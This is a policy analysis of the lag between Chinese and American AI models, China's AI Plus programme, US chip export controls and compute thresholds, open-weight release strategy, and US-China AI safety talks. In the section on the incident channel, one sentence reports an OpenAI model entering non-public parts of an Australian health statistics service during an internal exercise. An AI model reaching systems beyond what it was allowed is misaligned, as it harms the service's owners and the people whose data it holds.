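Chinese models have many foreign users too. In the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. China Daily reported that this was the most of any model there. That use brings in little money. Mozilla estimated in July that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use and earn 4 percent of the revenue. By that estimate, closed models earn roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of use.

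### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Raschka's method counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and was 93 days behind closed models, which were led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind, so Chinese open-weight models were about three months ahead of American ones.

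Other estimates are mostly longer. Hugging Face's autumn report put leading open models two to five months behind, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Mozilla's September update estimated 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks AI can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The longest recent estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April.

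| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face | Leading open models, autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | Open models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |

Part of the spread comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, so it recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It treats an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

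The choice of tests makes an even larger difference. CAISI borrowed a method from school exams in which models are the students and tasks are the questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. It converts the abilities to a points scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

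The gap was small on familiar kinds of test and large on newer or less public ones.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

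The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more persuasive. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the task. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, it ranked ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the evaluator Arena's text ranking while costing 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker performance at hacking. In a test using 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the strongest American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.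 In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

In Hugging Face's report, open models lagged further behind in scientific work than in software engineering. Kimi K3 solved 69 percent of the tasks in a software engineering test, and the leader solved 74 percent. On a test of scientific work at a computer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. That comparison exaggerates the gap because DeepSeek's Flash models are its smaller ones, but most of the open models tested scored below 10 percent.

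### Whether the lag has shrunk

Raschka's list of releases leaves out some months, which can be filled in by applying his method to Epoch AI's published scores. Qwen3 Thinking, for example, scored 145.3 when Alibaba released it on 25 July 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level on 16 April with 146.8, so Qwen3 Thinking was 100 days behind. Epoch's scores and Raschka's come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

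| Chinese model | Weights released | Days behind | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 | Raschka |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 100 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 173 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 153 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 | Raschka |

Chinese models were much further behind before 2025. According to Epoch AI, the lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. It averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. Since early 2025, new Chinese flagships have trailed by two to six months on these public scores, with no steady trend.

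The lag of open models as a group has changed even less, because American companies used to make the best ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, about as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The average lag Epoch AI found for open models rose slightly, from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. China's main gain was replacing Meta as the leading maker of open models.

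By some measures, the gap has narrowed recently. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in scores at 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. But such a gap can widen again within weeks, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's did after its release.

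These figures leave out models that labs have not released. If Anthropic had finished a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before selling it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about five months behind in December instead of three. Chinese labs can hold models back too, and some sell closed ones. In April 2026, Alibaba released its closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview on the same day as the open Kimi K2.6 came out, and the Qwen model scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index, 150.2 to 151.6. At that point, at least, open models were a fair guide to the best that China offered the public.

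### Before and after AI Plus

The State Council issued AI Plus on 26 August 2025. By then, Chinese models' lag had fallen from 14 months to about 100 days. It was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November 2026, so about nine tenths of the decline came before the programme. That share is approximate because the start and end points come from different scores.

Chinese progress on Epoch AI's index then stalled. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at the time, but it scored 145.1, no better than Qwen3 Thinking had in July. Over the same period the best American score rose from 147.4 to 154.0. The stall rules out any quick benefit from the programme, though a programme three months old could hardly have prevented it.

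Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, also places the turning point before AI Plus. He told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and about two to three months behind after its breakthrough. His estimate of the initial gap is larger than Epoch AI's.

DeepSeek's success also prompted other Chinese companies to publish more models. Baidu released no models on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before (Hugging Face, 2026). In that case a strong model led to wider use, the reverse of the order expected under an adoption strategy.

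The timing evidence is limited because Chinese people and firms were using AI long before the State Council set targets, and some local governments were already paying part of the cost in 2024. The test is therefore better evidence about the programme than about adoption in general. Adoption could also take years to improve models, in which case 2026 is too early to see the effect.

The lag fell from 173 days in January 2026 to 64 in November, as supporters of AI Plus would expect. But in those months Chinese labs were also distilling American models on a large scale and training on chips they rented abroad. Moonshot led the Chinese labs with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. It receives no session data from factories or offices that run Kimi on their own machines, so it seems unlikely to be the lab that benefited most from a programme to put AI into those workplaces.

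### Countries with more adoption and weaker models

Microsoft's ranking of countries by AI adoption hardly matches where the best models come from, which suggests that adoption alone isn't enough to produce them. Every model that led Epoch AI's index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, which ranks 21st for adoption. China, whose models were the closest behind, ranks 69th. The countries near the top of the adoption ranking buy or adapt most of the AI they use.

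| Country | Adoption, early 2026 | Main domestic models | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | Falcon, K2 Think | Trained at home; first K2 Think built on Alibaba's Qwen |
| Singapore | 63.4% | SEA-LION | Mostly Llama, Gemma and Qwen |
| France | 47.8% | Mistral's models | Trained by Mistral |
| South Korea | 37.1% | Models from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage | Government requires training from scratch |
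| India | 17.6% | Sarvam's models | First adapted from Llama and Mistral, later trained from scratch |

The United Arab Emirates has the highest AI adoption in the world, which Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* credits to early and consistent government policy. The country also tried early to build its own models. In May 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, then one of the best open models available. It scored 103.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126.0 for GPT-4, which was released two months earlier. Falcon-40B used about a ninetieth of GPT-4's training compute. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi built a reasoning model, K2 Think, by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5. K2 Think's successor used a base model that the university had trained itself.

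Singapore has concentrated on the languages of its region. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained its first small SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, then switched to adapting larger ones from Meta, Google and Alibaba. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists S$1 billion of public money for AI over five years and a target of 15,000 practitioners by 2028. That is S$200 million a year, which is sensible for adapting models and teaching people to use AI professionally, but far too little to train frontier models.

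South Korea's adoption grew by 6.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, faster than any other country's. Microsoft attributes an earlier jump to the release of GPT-5, an American model that was much better in Korean than previous models.

The South Korean government wants domestic models and chose five teams in August 2025 to build them, with a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading foreign models. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, whose model had reused a component from Qwen. The remaining teams receive public computing power, so the programme supports model building directly instead of relying on adoption to lead to it.

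India has far more people than the other countries in the table but a low rate of AI use. In 2024 its government approved a five-year programme worth about $1.25 billion, part of it for computing power that start-ups can rent cheaply. The best-known recipient, Sarvam, began by adapting Meta's Llama 2, later adapted a model from the French company Mistral, and in February 2026 released a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch. The five-year budget is about 0.2% of what the four largest American spenders planned to spend in 2026.

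Japan has tried to provide the chips directly. Its public ABCI 3.0 computer has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, which run about as fast as the H100 in large training runs. At the H100 rate used earlier, the whole machine could train a model like Qwen3-Max in about 71 days but would need six and a half years for one like Grok 4.

Among the high adopters, France is the strongest case for the idea that adoption leads to frontier models. Its people use AI more than Americans do, and Mistral trains its own models. In May 2025 Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as a model Anthropic had released seven months earlier. DeepSeek's updated R1, released the same month, scored 141.8. Mistral's founders had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, and they started the company in 2023, before it could have learned much from French adoption.

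### What the comparison cannot show

These cases are evidence against the claim that adoption alone is enough to produce frontier models, at least within the few years since ChatGPT appeared. They are much weaker evidence about whether adoption helps. The two countries with the highest adoption rates, the Emirates and Singapore, have about 17 million inhabitants between them, so even if everyone there used AI, they would have only a ninth as many users as Doubao. Many of those users also rely on foreign products, whose operators receive the data. High adoption in such countries is therefore a poor test of the data feedback loop, though it does test whether a population can use AI well.

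Some models are hard to assign to one country. Epoch AI listed Google's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom in its comparison with China, then under the United States alone in a later table. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If Gemini counts as partly British, then the United Kingdom, where 42.2 percent of working-age people use AI, has a frontier lab. But DeepMind began in 2010, long before chatbot adoption could have contributed to its founding.

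Microsoft's adoption figures also go back only to 2025, and their error for China may be as large as the gap they show. Ding's historical cases took decades, so three or four years of data might not show a slow effect.

Countries are hard to compare mainly because the useful cases differ in too many ways at once. The United States has a higher rate of adoption than China, but also more capital, more chips, more foreign users and older labs. Comparing the two cannot show which of these advantages produced the better models. A fair test would need a large country with wide use of its own AI products, free access to chips and no frontier lab at the start, and no country fits that description.

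South Korea comes closest. Its people are adopting AI quickly, it has its own large technology companies, and it can buy American chips. But its government is also paying for model training, so if a South Korean lab reached the frontier by 2030, adoption would again be only one possible reason.

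## What each answer means for compute governance

South Korea can buy as many American AI chips as it can pay for, but China can't. The rules that create this difference are a form of compute governance, which aims to shape AI through chips and data centres. Chips are easier to control than data or ideas because few companies can make the best ones, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them in buildings with as much power as a town. But chip rules limit frontier capability only to the extent that it depends on chips.

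### What the tools can detect and stop

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain buyers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the country's controls on chips. It grades chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

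Export controls stop sellers who obey the law, but not smugglers. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, roughly five to six times as many as it would take to train Grok 4 in 90 days.

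A compute threshold places legal duties on a developer once a model's training passes a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Regulators rely on developers to count operations honestly, although outsiders can sometimes estimate the total.

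Reporting rules let a government learn about a large training run, ideally before it ends. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP and very large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that another order, in June 2026, set up a government review of frontier models before release. Neither order gave Washington information about training inside China.

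Checks on cloud customers cover companies that rent chips instead of buying them. The data centre has to find out who a customer is and who owns it. These checks catch a lab that rents under its own name more easily than one that uses a shell company. For nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq, American officials had held that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to change this, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

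### One model, two thresholds

Luong estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is one and a half times the EU's threshold and 15 percent of California's. The EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk if Alibaba offers it in Europe, but California does not count it as a frontier model. Grok 4 is above both thresholds.

The estimate also has to be right. If Qwen3-Max's true training compute were a third lower, the model would be at the EU's threshold instead of clearly above it. Distillation is another problem, because the computation used to train the teacher model doesn't count towards the student's total. A lab can therefore gain some of a leading model's ability while staying under the threshold.

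Fixed thresholds also weaken as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and it would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 a few weeks later. Regulators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but the rules would then cover many more developers, most of them far from the frontier.

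### American rules up to December 2026

The United States first imposed broad controls on advanced chip exports to China in October 2022. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that BIS put too much weight on the speed of the links between chips and underestimated what a buyer could do with many weaker chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with those rules, and DeepSeek used it for both V3 and R1. In November 2023 BIS closed another gap by requiring licences for chip exports to companies headquartered in China, even when they operate elsewhere.

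The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted every country into three tiers, with favourable terms for 18 close allies, near-total restrictions for arms-embargoed countries and caps on chip imports for the rest. The rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also placed the first controls on model weights, which applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, but according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS only stopped enforcing it and left the text in the regulations.

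That left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese firms had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. According to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 stating that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed.

Meanwhile, the administration had loosened the rules for sales to China itself. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell the H200 and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, the buyer must screen its own remote users, and the sales must not delay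 American orders. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so the limit rises with American supply. For every 320,000 H200s that American customers receive, Chinese buyers could receive 160,000, enough to train a model like Grok 4 in about three months. But Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia imports kept Chinese buyers from receiving chips at that rate.

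In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to the models themselves, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes this as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Such a control can also limit distillation.

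The largest change took effect on 19 November, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

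The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sales. At the same time, BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since then.

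The exception that lets data centres run commercial recommender systems without a licence may be hard to police. These systems choose the videos or products a user sees, and the same chips can train a language model when fewer people are shopping. A data centre would therefore have to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is.

Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will refuse such sales, so the law would mainly stop the administration from reversing that policy.

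The MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). SMIC's older lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing could reduce the output of existing factories.

China objected in July, when members of Congress moved to put chip measures in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American allies object too. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden back the Netherlands in opposing the MATCH Act, according to Politico reporting relayed in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade chief wants allies to agree on controls instead of having them imposed.

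### If compute decides the frontier

If progress depends on training compute, chip controls delay a follower, and the length of the delay depends on how much compute they remove. If controls divide a lab's training compute by k, and the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the follower loses

delay = ln(k) / ln(g)

years. With fivefold annual growth, losing half its compute would put a lab about five months further behind.

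That delay is too long, because followers also copy. At the same rate, the 33-fold gap between Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max would mean a 26-month lag, but most recent estimates are four to eight months, or about 15 to 30 percent of that. The last column of the table reduces the delay by the same proportion.

| Training compute left to the lab | Added delay if compute decides everything | Added delay if copying continues as before |
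|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 months | 1 to 2 months |
| A fifth | 12 months | 2 to 4 months |
| A tenth | 17 months | 3 to 5 months |

Moonshot could end up near the second row if it lost all its foreign computing power. DeepSeek's researchers expected a similar delay if distillation ended completely. Chip controls alone would probably delay Chinese labs by a few months. To delay them by a year or more, the United States would also have to stop most copying, which is much harder.

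The limit in the November rule is low enough to affect training. About 760 H100s running for a year would do just under 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. A lab could rent that many chips from several unconnected data centres, but it couldn't easily combine them in one training run.

Equipment controls take longer to work than chip bans, but their effects last longer. A ban on chips takes effect within months, and smugglers or domestic factories then start to fill the gap. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC has stayed five or more years behind TSMC. If compute determines who builds frontier models, the equipment controls in the MATCH Act may therefore matter more than another limit on Nvidia's chips, but they need the cooperation of governments that oppose them.

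### If adoption builds capability

Luong's paper argues that chip controls miss the data and small models that come from wide use. The arithmetic supports this. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, so adapting a 7-billion-parameter model to a billion tokens of factory records takes

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

or about 29 hours on a single H100. The EU's threshold is about 240,000 times higher. No licence, report or customer check would reveal work on this scale, and a weaker Chinese chip could do it in a few days.

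If small models trained on factory records turned out to be the main route to frontier capability, American chip controls would cost Nvidia and its customers money without protecting the American lead. Governments could try to control data instead, or restrict foreign access to strong models that labs use to improve their data, but rules on chips cover neither.

But the evidence for that route is weakest at its last step. Even with its users' data, Cursor needed a huge supply of chips to build Grok 4.5. A Chinese lab with excellent data from AI Plus would also need a huge supply, and chip controls would apply then. Chip controls would have no effect on the route only where small models are the final product, as they may be in robotics and manufacturing.

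Reinforcement learning makes the last step harder to monitor, because separate data centres can generate the model's attempts at problems and send back the results. BIS would probably treat sites that cooperate this closely as linked, but someone would first have to notice the connection.

### If use matters more than leadership

Under Ding's theory, the most important chips are those that run models for use across the economy. Memory speed often limits these chips, because they have to read the weights a model is using from memory to produce a token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, or 32 gigabytes at one byte each. A chip that reads 6,500 gigabytes a second, the ceiling in the January rule, could read them about 200 times a second, and each reading can serve many users. The H200, at 4,800 gigabytes a second, could read them about 150 times a second.

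The limit on memory speed therefore restricts adoption as well as training. The November rule also covers running models. At 1,000 to 5,000 tokens a second per chip, 760 H100s could produce 66 billion to 330 billion tokens a day, about 1 percent or less of what China used in late 2025. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training home and serve users from abroad. The labs would need many small, unconnected sites to do so without licences.

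Restricting these chips is harder to justify than restricting training. BIS defends its rule by pointing to weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but most of the affected computing would go to tasks such as summarising contracts and answering customers. If AI diffusion makes a country more powerful, a government might want to slow a rival's economy. It would then be competing economically in the name of security, and fewer allies might join the restrictions.

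The United States also has an interest in spreading its own technology. The exemption for American companies in the five new countries lets firms such as Microsoft keep building data centres there while local buyers wait for licences. But a Malaysian or Brazilian firm that can't be sure of getting Nvidia chips has more reason to consider Huawei's.

### What published weights do to the controls

Chip controls can slow the training of the next model, but they cannot withdraw one that a lab has already published. The November rule applies to computing power supplied to Chinese companies. It appears not to cover an American or Singaporean cloud company that runs Kimi for its own non-Chinese customers, so a Chinese lab can reach users abroad without renting chips there.

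Governments have tried to restrict copyable software before. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but knowledge of it spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 officials had largely dismantled the restrictions. The weights of the largest models are less portable in practice than encryption software was. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, so smaller organisations may have to wait for reduced versions.

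Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what a lab gains by withholding a model that is useful for both attack and defence. The lab can offer controlled access through its own service, give selected defenders a copy before releasing it to everyone, or publish the weights, either with safeguards or with few restrictions. Skilled attackers and ordinary defenders who are shut out look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a distilled model or a foreign release.

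The model assumes that each group finds one at a constant average rate, λ, so the chance of having a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's starting case, skilled attackers obtain a substitute for a withheld model at a rate (λ) of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 61 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model at the start would therefore increase defenders' access more than attackers'. Withholding it gives attackers better access than defenders whenever the attackers' rate is higher.

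This doesn't settle whether to publish the weights. Unskilled attackers gain the most from a release because they have few other routes, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. In the model's starting case, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years before publishing with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that as advice because 1.72 years is close to the model's two-year maximum.

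A head start helps only if defenders use it. Under the starting values, defenders with a one-year window have about a 70 percent chance of putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute. If defenders work at a fifth of their starting speed and attackers find substitutes about four times as fast, the chance falls to 11 percent, and even an unlimited window would barely raise it.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases with the narrowest range of assumptions and in 32.3 percent with a wider range. The results are more useful for identifying which facts matter, such as how quickly defenders act, than for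 choosing a policy.

For compute governance, the useful part of the model is λ. Chip controls lower λ if they delay the next strong Chinese open model, and each new open release raises it. But a delay also affects defenders, who often use the same open models as attackers. The model treats the groups' searches as independent and leaves out shocks that affect everyone at once, such as the November rule, so Commey's figures can't be used to estimate that rule's effect.

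Cheap open models also reduce what attackers pay. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Whether controls push a country towards diffusion

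Critics argue that the controls encourage the strategy they are meant to defeat, because a country that can't buy the best chips will try to do more with weaker ones, share its models and build its own hardware. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little computation. A country needs these skills to spread AI widely. Similarly, Europe, Russia and China all paid for their own satellite navigation systems rather than depend on a signal the United States could deny them.

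The evidence on timing is mixed. Jin and colleagues report an association between the controls and the shift but don't claim that the controls caused it. Their review of Chinese policy traces support for open innovation to 2015 and finds technological self-reliance among the national priorities of the Five-Year Plan that began in 2016. The government set up its chip fund in 2014. China was already moving in this direction before the controls, which probably sped it up.

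Supporters of the controls can also point to what happened when Washington relaxed them. In January 2026 Chinese companies gained a legal way to buy the H200, a far better chip for training than most of what they could buy at home, but Beijing kept its restrictions on Nvidia imports. If the US controls were the main reason for China's shift to domestic hardware, relaxing them should have weakened that shift.

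If compute determines who builds frontier models, American export controls that steer Chinese labs towards cheap, efficient models have achieved much of their purpose. If adoption matters more than leading at the frontier, those controls may have strengthened China's position. They have more clearly helped Huawei and Cambricon by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, although controls on chipmaking equipment still limit how many chips the two companies can supply.

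## What each answer means for international safety coordination

A government can impose a chip rule on its own, but safety coordination requires rivals to agree, and at the frontier those rivals are mainly the United States and China. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The terms each country would accept depend partly on whether China can reach the frontier without matching American computing power.

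### From Beijing to Shenzhen

An earlier attempt at talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither country made its policy conditional on the other's.

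Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American firms could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed.

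At their Beijing summit in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the aim as a protocol of best practices for keeping models away from non-state groups. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

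Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two leaders agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue.

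On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the intrusion was deliberate.

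Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on foreign data centres took effect. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention the incident channel or a November round of the dialogue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement after the meeting that both leaders had agreed humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A fourth meeting should follow in mid-December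 at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026 in Shanghai, the planned headquarters.

Chinese officials present the organization mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. At the conference where the countries signed, China's planning agency published a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan in eight areas, one of which was security governance. That emphasis suits a strategy built on adoption, since members may become customers for Chinese models. It also suits many of the members. In consultations before a UN meeting on AI in Geneva that month, governments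 were the only group that ranked help with building capacity first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first.

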